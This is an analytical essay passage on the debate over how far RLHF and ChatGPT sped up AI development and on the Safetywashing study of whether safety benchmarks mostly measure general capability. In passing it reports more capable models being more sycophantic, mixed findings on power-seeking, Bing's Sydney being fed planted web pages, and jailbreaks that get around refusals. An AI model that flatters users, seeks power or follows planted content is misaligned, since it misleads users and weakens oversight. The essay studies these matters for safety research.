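Christiano added the footnote with the "few days" estimate long after posting, because people were reading his post in very different ways. He "wildly" guessed that he was among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most in those years, but not the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three-tenths of a percent of four years is about four days.

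The estimates of a few days and 4–8 weeks may be compatible, because the first covers a single researcher and the second covers everyone who worked on RLHF. For example, if Christiano deserved a tenth of the credit for RLHF, his share of 4–8 weeks would be three to six days. The main disagreements are over the size of ChatGPT's effect, for which Habryka's lowest guess is twice Christiano's highest, and over how much of that effect came from RLHF.

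In February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. Fast growth is good evidence that ChatGPT mattered, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI could have made a similar product without RLHF.

### Could supervised training have done the job?

OpenAI had released two models that allow a rough comparison of supervised learning and reinforcement learning. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on answers that people had written and on the model's own answers that reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and the PPO algorithm, as it had for InstructGPT. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons on similar tasks in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but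 modest amount.

This comparison could overstate or understate what RLHF contributed. OpenAI may also have given text-davinci-003 newer data or other improvements, which would account for some of the gap. But text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, so the gap leaves out whatever those ratings contributed. Some researchers would call 002's training a form of RLHF too. On that broad definition, the comparison shows only that a developer can get far without reinforcement learning, and human feedback could still have been essential.

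The InstructGPT experiments are a cleaner test, and they favour Habryka somewhat. Labellers preferred the RLHF model to the one trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works "nearly as well". But this is far from showing that a chatbot trained by imitation would have flopped, especially as most of the prompts came from developers trying out a tool rather than people chatting.

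A chatbot's worst answers may matter more here than its average quality. A large company can sell a slightly dull chatbot but may not dare to release one that occasionally insults or threatens its users. One commenter guessed that RLHF has only a modest advantage in producing good answers and a bigger one in preventing bad ones. If so, Habryka could be right about the bottleneck even if Christiano is right about the head-to-head comparisons. Christiano also disagreed with Habryka about the earlier chatbots. He thought their main problem was that the underlying models were far weaker.

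The chatbot that Microsoft launched in its search engine Bing in February 2023 looked like a natural experiment on the effect of RLHF. Known as Sydney, it quickly became notorious for hostile and unhinged replies. Habryka believed that Microsoft had used a strong model with the best training available other than RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had made the difference between a successful product and an embarrassing one.

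The experiment has several weaknesses. Habryka's belief that Sydney had no RLHF came from a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, and not from Microsoft. Sydney could also search the web, and some users deliberately planted pages for it to find, so it faced a kind of attack that ChatGPT didn't. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which had RLHF, did not. If Sydney's problems came from careless supervised training, a careful team might have done much better with the same method. Habryka doubted this and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Bing with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

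*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former OpenAI researcher who sides with Habryka, states as fact that Sydney lacked RLHF, but the original guess doesn't support that certainty. Even with that doubt and the doubt about how careful Microsoft was, Sydney is some evidence for Habryka, because it shows that a strong model and a chat window were not enough for a well-behaved product.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, also thinks that RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he points out that earlier chatbots were often offensive, and that users, governments and the media welcomed ChatGPT's politeness. This is a plausible account of how RLHF helped, though good supervised training without RLHF might have made ChatGPT polite enough. The evidence supports giving RLHF a substantial share of the credit for ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that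 the share is half.

### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano thought RLHF was certain to come sooner or later, because the idea is simple and more people would have reason to try it as language models became more valuable. He thought John Schulman, for example, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT.

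Habryka was unimpressed by this example because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's circle. Apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked, he knew of none at companies focused on capabilities. He also took the delay between GPT-3 and ChatGPT as a sign that nobody else was about to do RLHF. He put the delay at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which helps his case. Christiano replied that OpenAI had improved its models significantly in the meantime, so the lack of RLHF was not the only reason for the delay.

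*What just happened?* adds some history from inside OpenAI, which its writer joined in 2021. Schulman was then working on WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. He gave an alignment reason for the project, roughly that models able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. WebGPT was ChatGPT's direct predecessor, and one member of the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web".

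The people most likely to replace Christiano's team were also largely motivated by safety, which weakens the replaceability argument when a whole community uses it. Suppose three safety-minded teams could each develop RLHF in the same year, and a purely commercial team would get there two years later. Any one of the three could hold back without delaying RLHF, so each could truthfully say that its work made no difference, but if all three held back, RLHF would arrive two years later. Judging one researcher's career therefore requires a different counterfactual from judging what a funder or a movement should have encouraged.

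Another commenter used replaceability to argue against Christiano. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the commenter reasoned, then his work had no effect, good or bad, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," Christiano replied, adding that by the commenter's logic nobody could object to scaling up language models either, because someone else would have done it. And if RLHF did depend on him, he argued, one would still have to weigh the harm against the benefit.

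The point is easy to put in symbols. If research brings a method forward by t months, and each month has a safety benefit b and a harm h, the net effect is:

net effect = (b − h) × t

Replaceability only makes t smaller, so it can't turn a harmful project into a good one, or the reverse. Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF had been inconsistent about replaceability. As he remembered earlier conversations, they had explained the benefits of their work by arguing that it probably wouldn't happen without them, but he was now hearing that it was inevitable. He said he might be misremembering Christiano's part in those conversations, and Christiano said he had never thought RLHF wouldn't happen.

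Christiano can argue that the early months did little harm. His team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, so h was low, and safety researchers could meanwhile start on the next problem. But by his own account b was low as well. Most of the follow-up methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, did not work well with GPT-3. He had expected some of them to start working on much smaller models, but was off by a factor of about 100. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work, since researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and used the time to work on methods that suit small models.

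On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, Christiano described RLHF as "mostly a case of acceleration", since he expected it to be developed at some point anyway. He was claiming only modest credit, but his description also means that the people who brought RLHF forward are partly responsible for whatever good or harm it did in the extra years.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also doubted that avoiding RLHF would have delayed powerful AI by much. He thought people would have kept underestimating language models, and investment would have stayed lower, until someone discovered how much the models could do. Money and talent would then have arrived quickly. The unused potential that builds up while progress is held back, and is later realized abruptly, is called an overhang.

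He would rather have the progress early. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, and a sudden jump would shorten that period. For the same reason, he would prefer the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. A developer that has spent only $1 billion can quickly spend ten times as much and leap ahead, which is harder for one that has already spent $10 billion. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and voters would oppose new ones.

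In January 2023 Christiano thought that effects like these would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF. On the podcast he guessed that if the world slowed AI development by a year now, it would lose half to two-thirds of that delay later as developers made the easiest advances faster, leaving a lasting delay of four to six months. The same rate would reduce the 4–8 weeks implied by Habryka's figures to about one to four weeks, assuming Habryka hadn't already allowed for it.

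*What just happened?* disputes this reasoning. Doing things earlier usually lets people do more later, and Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development, which implies that early gains compound. Progress can slow down later only if something else becomes the bottleneck. But safety advocates have used overhangs to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which leaves fewer things that could be the bottleneck.

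The best remaining candidate for a bottleneck was hardware, because chip production takes years to expand. The essay's writer replies that many safety researchers now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software on existing chips. If they are right, a shortage of chips won't hold progress back at the end, and the early acceleration will have brought the dangerous period closer. The writer doesn't expect such a singularity, but thinks that people who do can no longer rely on the overhang argument.

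The argument is most convincing for RLHF as a technique. RLHF took very little computation compared with pretraining, so a company that had ignored it could have caught up within months. The argument is less convincing for the effects of ChatGPT. Data centres, chip factories and experienced engineers take years to build up, and a company that starts a year late can't easily catch up. If RLHF sped up AI mainly by attracting investment, less of that speedup would be offset later than the technique alone would suggest.

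### More companies in the race

Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into building AGI, and in particular that Microsoft and Google would race each other. He considered them less careful than the leaders of the existing AGI companies, and thought regulation would be much harder once both had committed themselves to AI. Christiano agreed that new entrants were probably more important than the change in timing.

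One commenter was more hopeful about regulation, because large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and their smaller competitors can't, and because a run of startling AI products might make the public more willing to support limits. Christiano said on the podcast that by October 2023 governments and the public were preparing for AI much faster than before ChatGPT, and he was glad that the policy discussions were happening. He still guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been net negative, though he was unsure and thought it much less harmful than speeding up AI as a whole.

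Christiano also argued there that if slower AI were valuable only because it gave people more time for alignment, it would make no sense to give up alignment research to slow AI down. On this reasoning, acceleration counts against alignment research only if the world is using the time for something else, such as writing laws, building institutions and preparing for authoritarian misuse. Christiano thinks it is, and that slower AI is therefore better. He still expects alignment research to do more good than harm, because he thinks it can significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover while speeding up AI by less than a year.

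Nielsen comes to the opposite conclusion because he worries about a different danger. He thinks artificial superintelligence would give people the power to make catastrophic weapons, whether or not it stayed under human control. Alignment makes AI systems more attractive to customers and governments, so it brings this power closer, and other groups can train less restricted versions of the same systems. He wrote that he believed many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and that he desperately hoped to be wrong. Even if Nielsen and Christiano agreed that RLHF had brought AGI forward by six weeks, they could still disagree about whether the research had been worth doing.

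### The people who trained the models

Christiano wrote that the big argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models in the first place, and he thought that critics who focused on RLHF had a weaker case. His estimate of a few days covers both kinds of work. The two were closely connected, because OpenAI's safety researchers had to build a good deal of software for large models before they could apply RLHF to language, and they did so while colleagues were developing GPT-2.

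Other accounts support this concession. In *openai mojo*, Branwen argues that OpenAI outdid richer competitors around 2020 because it had better taste in research. He lists Christiano, Dario Amodei and the rest of the safety team that worked on RLHF among the people responsible. *What just happened?* credits Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, with the push from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and with leading the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised processors. It says he justified this in significant part by saying that it would help alignment research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values.

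The essay's writer understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI, while his colleague Geoffrey Irving supported it. Irving, who led the first project to apply RLHF to language models, recalled that the researchers struggled for a while to get the models to follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger.

This makes it harder to decide how much acceleration to attribute to RLHF. The technique did not require OpenAI to train GPT-3, and improving RLHF on an existing model does not make the next one larger. But RLHF gave safety researchers a reason to want larger models, and it gave OpenAI's leaders a safety reason to build them. An assessment of a single RLHF paper can reasonably leave GPT-3 out, but an assessment of OpenAI's early safety programme has to include it. The harm from acceleration could then be much larger than anything Christiano and Habryka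 estimated for RLHF.

### What happened after 2023

Habryka's forecast of a race has held up well. *What just happened?* reports that AI investment made up 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies were spending more on capital investment than the whole world invested in oil and gas production. By comparison, $10 billion is small. Nielsen also says that ChatGPT helped start a furious and lavishly funded race. The investment figures can't show that ChatGPT caused the boom, however, because Christiano expected people to notice what language models could do by the time of GPT-4 anyway.

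Spending was still climbing then, so the slowdown that the overhang argument predicts had not appeared. But the argument predicts only that growth will be slower than it would have been without the early start, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The essay calls the hardware version of the argument unfalsifiable for this reason.

Christiano's prediction that others would adopt RLHF is equally hard to check. Developers widely adopted it and related methods, but after ChatGPT's success had shown that RLHF was commercially valuable. A fair test would have required a company with no ties to OpenAI's safety team to build its own version before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Habryka could not find one.

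## Do safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability?

The argument over how much RLHF sped up AI may never be settled, because nobody can rerun 2022 without it. It is easier to test whether a safety score would have risen anyway as models became more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika had found that anomaly detection scores rose this way in image classifiers. *Safetywashing*, a paper led by Richard Ren and Steven Basart with Hendrycks and Mazeika among its twelve authors, looked for the same pattern in dozens of language models. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track general capability closely.

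In the earlier notation, they asked how much of a model's safety score comes from f(c), the score its capability alone would predict. If nearly all of it does, a higher score is poor evidence of differential safety progress.

### One number for capability

Ren and colleagues began by giving each model a single capabilities score based on 12 benchmarks, which include mathematics problems, medical exam questions, logic puzzles and tests of everyday common sense. They tested 27 base models, which had gone through pretraining only, and 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They analysed the two groups separately.

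An invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks shows how the calculation works. The last two columns are safety benchmarks, which are used later.

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness quiz | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | 50 | −1.62 | 30 | 62 |
| Birch | 30 | 45 | −1.43 | 28 | 80 |
| Cedar | 40 | 60 | 0.00 | 41 | 55 |
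| Elm | 50 | 70 | 1.12 | 55 | 71 |
| Oak | 60 | 75 | 1.93 | 52 | 50 |

The mathematics scores are more spread out than the knowledge scores, so adding them would give mathematics more influence. To prevent this, the researchers standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Oak's 60 in mathematics is 20 points above the average and the standard deviation is 14.1, so its standardised mathematics score is 1.41. Its standardised knowledge score is 1.32.

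Now imagine a chart with one dot per model, with standardised mathematics scores along the bottom and standardised knowledge scores up the side. Models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the other, so the dots lie close to a diagonal line. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the dots spread out most, called the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction. For Oak:

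capabilities score = (1.41 + 1.32) / √2 = 1.93

In this example, the first component captures 97% of the variance (the total spread of the dots), so replacing the two scores with one loses very little information.

The method always weights two benchmarks equally, but with 12 it gives more weight to those whose results agree with the rest. The weighting probably matters little. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post about the work, one of the researchers suspected that a plain average would have given very similar findings.

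The first component captured 70.8% of the variance across the 12 benchmarks for the chat models and 78.3% for the base models. The chat models' scores on this component ranged from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85, for Mistral's far larger Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the group's average, so the scores only compare these models with one another.

That leaves almost 30% of the variance among chat models unexplained, but there is good evidence that the score reflects something general. Among base models, its rank correlation with the computation used in training was 96.5%, even though the researchers calculated the score from benchmark results alone. Epoch AI's later *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension also approximates models' results well on a larger collection of 39 benchmarks.

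### Comparing two rankings

The next step was to compare the capabilities score with each safety benchmark. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's place in one ranking and its place in the other, then with no ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

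In the invented table, the models rank in almost the same order on the truthfulness quiz as on the capabilities score. Ash and Birch swap places, and so do Elm and Oak. Four models are each one place out, so the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. On resistance to attacks, Birch comes first and Oak last. The sum of d² is 30, and the correlation is 1 − 180/120 = −0.5.

*Safetywashing* gives these figures as percentages, so the quiz would have a capabilities correlation of 80% and the attack test one of −50%. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that the capability and safety rankings have in common, so a correlation of 80% means they share 64% of their variance, not 80%.

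Ren and colleagues reversed some safety scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. For example, they measured the share of attacks that failed. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models tend to get better safety scores, and a negative one means the opposite.

The correlation also doesn't measure how much the scores vary. If every model scores about the same on a benchmark, a company can't advertise much progress on it, even if the small differences correlate perfectly with capability. The researchers therefore looked at the slope, or how much the safety score rises with each point of capability. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had both a high correlation and a steep slope.

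### What the scores tracked

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues compared the capability benchmarks with one another. For chat models, the average correlation between them was 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. A safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability is therefore hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. They also noted that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. They counted correlations under 40% as low.

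These are the results for chat models on the main benchmarks.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Draws correct inferences from text chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Picks the true answer over a common misconception | 81.2% |
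| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge model rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fill gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Refuses harmful requests despite attempts to trick it | −28.4% to −42.8% |
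| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The safety benchmarks TruthfulQA and ETHICS correlate more strongly with the capabilities score than MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that is itself part of the score. The correlation for MATH is 61.5%, well below the figures for the other two. The correlations alone would be no reason to class MATH as a capability benchmark and TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark.

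QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge. The GPQA paper says the benchmark's difficulty should make realistic oversight experiments possible. Both benchmarks' questions are ordinary tests of reading and science, so more capable models should score higher on them.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are directly relevant to the dispute about RLHF because both give higher scores to the kind of answers that RLHF trains a model to produce. Base models' MT-Bench scores also had a 64.2% correlation with their capability, and some of the best base models scored higher than many chat models. This supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's claim that people prefer smarter models.

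RLHF can raise a model's preference score without raising its benchmark scores. InstructGPT gained as much in labellers' preferences as a hundredfold increase in size might have brought, while its benchmark scores stayed level or fell. On a chart of preference against capability, RLHF moved the model far above the trend line. Developers can raise preference scores by scaling a model up or by applying RLHF, and the score alone doesn't show which they did.

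WMDP has a negative correlation with capability because of how it is scored. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that test knowledge useful to an attacker, and the researchers counted correct answers against the model. More capable models know more about these subjects, so they score lower. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more surprising. More capable models were more inclined to give users the answers they seemed to want, and the correlation was almost the same for base models, at −65.6%.

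The 40% line is a rule of thumb, and several benchmarks fall between it and the 67.5% average. Ren and colleagues call Chatbot Arena's correlation of 62.1% high, but they call the 57.8% for IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, moderate. Data from only 26 models can't support such fine distinctions. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70%, even if one treats the models as independent. They aren't fully independent, since eight belong to one Qwen series. The gap between TruthfulQA and the jailbreak tests is much too large for this uncertainty to matter.

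### Small changes to a test

Benchmarks in the same category often gave opposite results, and sometimes two versions of one benchmark did. An ambiguous BBQ question might mention an old man and a young man in a phone shop and ask which of them was confused, without giving enough information to tell. A model passes by answering that it can't be determined. The disambiguated version adds the missing information, so it tests reading comprehension. The capabilities correlation is −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the disambiguated ones.

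TruthfulQA has a similar split. The 81.2% in the table is for a multiple-choice version. When chat models wrote their own answers and a judge checked only whether they were true, the correlation was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative. A weak model can do well on truth alone by saying "I have no comment", but it needs knowledge to be both truthful and informative.

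Whether following instructions counts as a safety property or a capability may depend on how hard someone is trying to make the model fail. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as writing a certain number of words. RuLES tests whether a model keeps to rules during a conversation. Its correlation with general capability was 41.6% in straightforward cases but 16.1% when users tried to talk the model out of the rules, which suggests that keeping to a rule under pressure is a different skill from understanding it.

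Tests of robustness to hostile inputs were similarly divided, with some correlating positively with capability and others negatively. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to a set of ordinary language tasks called GLUE. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the corresponding GLUE tasks, so the additions did not make it less correlated with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, had negative correlations. For image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of confusing photographs, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy on pictures that an attacker had altered pixel by pixel to fool the classifier had a −41.8% correlation. *Safetywashing* suggests that fixed tests are more likely than attacks that adapt to the model to measure capability.

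The distinction between what a model knows and how it behaves also fits much of the data. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it does. A model can learn from pretraining text what people consider wrong, just as it learns chemistry, without becoming less inclined to do it. The researchers offered this distinction tentatively and warned against using it in place of measurement.

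### Arguments that predicted too little

That warning reflects one of the main claims of *Safetywashing*, that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety properties will improve with capability. Most of its chapters on safety topics list what it calls dubious intuitive arguments for and against working on them. For adversarial robustness, one argument compares a model to a person who tolerates poison well but is no smarter for it, which suggests that robustness is separate from capability. Another holds that a real superintelligence wouldn't fall for trivial tricks, so scaling will solve the problem. The measurements agree with the first argument for jailbreaks and with the second for ANLI, and neither argument provides a way to predict which benchmarks will improve with capability.

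The team also draws a much stronger conclusion, that alignment theory, meaning reasoning from large-scale risks down to particular research projects, is a counterproductive way to guide machine-learning research on safety. They exempt speculation that only aims to identify possible failures. Their evidence supports the advice to measure, but it is too weak to support this conclusion. Hendrycks wrote the arguments on both sides himself, and nobody asked proponents of alignment theory to predict the correlations and then scored their answers. The team also used a verbal argument successfully when they left out the debate over weapons knowledge because its negative correlation was obvious beforehand.

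### Why a better Brier score can hide worse calibration

Calibration is the clearest example of how a metric can mix safety with capability, because a formula shows exactly how the two combine. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's reported confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Ren and colleagues also used the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which compares a model's confidence directly with how often it is right.

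Take two invented models that report the same confidence on every question. Model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Model B is right 90% of the time and always reports 99%. Model A is perfectly calibrated, and model B is overconfident, since it makes ten times as many mistakes as it admits to. Their Brier scores are:

A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

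B: 0.9 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.99)² = 0.0001 + 0.0980 = 0.098

Model B's Brier score is far better, but its calibration error is 0.09 and A's is 0. To see why, let a be the share of answers that are right and p the reported confidence. The Brier score then splits into two parts:

Brier score = (a − p)² + a(1 − a)

The term (a − p)² is the squared calibration error, which is 0 for A and 0.0081 for B. The refinement term, a(1 − a), depends only on accuracy in this example, and is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B. B has the better Brier score only because it is right more often, and its overconfidence slightly reduces that advantage. For models whose confidence varies from question to question, both terms become averages over the confidence levels.

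In real models, the Brier score also correlates with accuracy much more strongly than the RMS calibration error does. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, chat models' accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with their Brier scores and a 20.1% correlation with their RMS calibration errors. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. A developer who trains a larger model can therefore report a better Brier score as progress on calibration, even if the model is no better at judging its own reliability.

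The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, as long as accuracy stays the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to that condition once a metric becomes popular. Early studies of how image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used scores that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer metrics that remove capability by design, such as the RMS calibration error, which drops the Brier score's refinement term.

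### How capability gains acquire a safety label

Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing can arise, even when people sincerely believe that their work improves safety. First, readers tend to count a paper as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, even if the same paper would have passed for capabilities work under other names. Second, companies want to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching, and can report rising scores on safety benchmarks that track capability. Third, researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe a project in terms of safety if the funder cares about safety, even when most of the advance will be in capability.

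These accounts of incentives are plausible, but the study gives a few examples rather than an estimate of how common each one is. Google DeepMind reported results on the disambiguated BBQ questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models, although BBQ's creators had presented those questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. The team also found people using the term "scalable oversight" for work on step-by-step feedback that improves mathematical performance.

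The jangle fallacy is psychologists' term for the mistake of believing that two things are different because they have different names. A developer who runs a truthfulness test and a knowledge test may think two separate qualities have improved when both scores reflect the same one. Someone who counts safety researchers by their project titles could make the same mistake.

### The bitter lesson

*Safetywashing* also makes an argument about where safety researchers should spend their time. It starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that AI methods that make good use of more computation keep outperforming methods designed for a fixed amount. Computation gets cheaper, so researchers who spend years working around a weakness of current models often see larger models overcome it without their help.

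Applied to safety, the argument is that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and scores on it rise with capability, companies will improve that property anyway as they build better models. Safety researchers who work on it only make the improvement arrive a little sooner. They could instead work on a property that doesn't improve with capability, such as resistance to jailbreaks, or on one that gets worse, such as sycophancy. These problems will remain in the next generation of models unless someone works on them. This argument extends the objection that the work would have happened anyway from a single project to a whole research area.

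Ren and colleagues want new safety benchmarks to have low capabilities correlations, but they want new safety methods to raise those correlations. These aims are compatible because a low correlation marks a problem that scaling won't solve, and the best solution would be a training method that makes the safety score rise with capability from then on. Every later model would then be safer without extra effort, and researchers could move to another problem.

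Chat training seems to have weakened the tendency of more capable models to comply with harmful requests. When the team gave models plain harmful requests, the correlation between capability and safe responses was −65.5% for base models and −18.2% for chat models. On a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −19.6% for base models and 40.4% for chat models. The team credits RLHF with a similar change for toxic language, which now declines as models get larger. These results count in favour of training methods that critics would discount for making models more useful.

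The argument assumes that the benchmark captures the property people care about and that capability gains will improve that property enough. *Safetywashing* concedes that some scores highly correlated with capability will improve without the problem being fully solved. In anomaly detection, for example, the trend line reached an AUROC of only about 88% at perfect accuracy. A rising truthfulness score also doesn't mean that the model is safer overall, because the capability gain that raises it also gives the model more of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests for. The researchers warn against assuming that AI becomes safer as it becomes more capable.

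### Two versions of the paper

The study has two versions, which differ in their argument, data and some results. The figures so far come from the preprint, which the team revised in December 2024. The other version appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The preprint's abstract is about safetywashing and proposes defining AI safety research as a set of goals that experiments can separate from generic capability gains. In the proceedings, the word "safetywashing" appears in the title but not in the abstract, which starts from the bitter lesson and argues that safety researchers should prioritise metrics that don't correlate highly with scale. The conference website lists the poster under a different title, *Quantifying the Bitter Lesson: How Safety Benchmarks Measure Capabilities Instead of Safety*.

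The version in the proceedings also treats high correlations with capability as less of a concern. It calls it "a good outcome" when a meaningful safety metric rises with capability, because scaling may largely solve the problem. It adds that such properties are still worth measuring, especially dangerous capabilities. The preprint stresses that companies can use these benchmarks to pass off capability gains as safety progress. Both can be right about TruthfulQA, since a higher score may mean that a model repeats fewer misconceptions and still be a poor reason to praise the developer's safety work.

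| For chat models | Preprint | Proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | 12 | 14 |
| Models | 26 | 22 |
| Variance captured by the first component | 70.8% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% | 83% |
| ETHICS | 82.2% | 80% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −73% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power-seeking | −46.1% | 46% |

The strong correlations barely change between the preprint and the proceedings version, but two of the weaker ones change sign. The change for MACHIAVELLI matters most, because the proceedings version concludes from it that power-seeking declines as models become more capable, while the preprint's figure implies the opposite. The two numbers are nearly equal in size, so one version may have the sign reversed. Until someone settles this, the result is not evidence in either direction. The change for BBQ is easier to attribute to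 the different sets of models and benchmarks.

The versions also differ on the Brier score. The proceedings version reports that the score gets slightly worse as capability rises, and attributes this to overconfidence. The preprint finds that it improves almost in step with accuracy, as the formula suggests it should. Both find that calibration error has little to do with capability. The proceedings version adds an experiment in which the researchers rescaled each model's confidence using temperature tuning, a correction that takes little compute. The average calibration error fell from 39% to 18%, by roughly the same amount for weak and strong models. This is a very pure example of differential safety progress, since rescaling a model's confidence doesn't change which answers it chooses.

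GPQA is a safety benchmark in the preprint but one of the 14 capability benchmarks in the proceedings. Its correlation with general capabilities is high enough to justify the move, but the move also shows how much the count of "safety benchmarks that measure capability" depends on which benchmarks are classed as safety benchmarks. The preprint's "around half" describes the benchmarks its team selected. In its year-end newsletter, the Center for AI Safety wrote that most language-model benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities, "even safety benchmarks". Readers could easily take this for a stronger finding about safety benchmarks than the paper contains.

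### Models from 2024 and earlier

The main analysis uses only language models from 2024 or earlier whose weights anyone can download. The team mostly left out commercial models because some of the tests need probabilities that the companies don't release. When they added GPT-4o to the capability comparison, it clearly outperformed every other model, so the correlations describe models that were behind the best of their time.

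A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can change as models improve. Ren and colleagues think that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct from general capability in earlier, less capable models, and they advise developers to recheck safety benchmarks as training methods change. Newer studies have begun to do this, and critics have questioned what such correlations can prove.

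The overall capabilities score may be a less reliable predictor of safety benchmark results for reasoning models. The proceedings version split the score into mathematics, knowledge and common sense. In the models tested, several safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with knowledge than with mathematics. TruthfulQA's correlation was 86.0% with knowledge and 61.1% with mathematics, and ETHICS had a similar gap. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly trains models on mathematics and code, so a model that gains a great deal from it may improve less on TruthfulQA than its overall capabilities score would suggest.

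## What does a high correlation prove?

A high capabilities correlation is evidence that a safety score will rise as models improve, even if no safety researcher works on it. It is much weaker evidence that research on that safety property speeds up AI. A critic who calls a project "really capabilities research" might mean either claim, but each can be true without the other.

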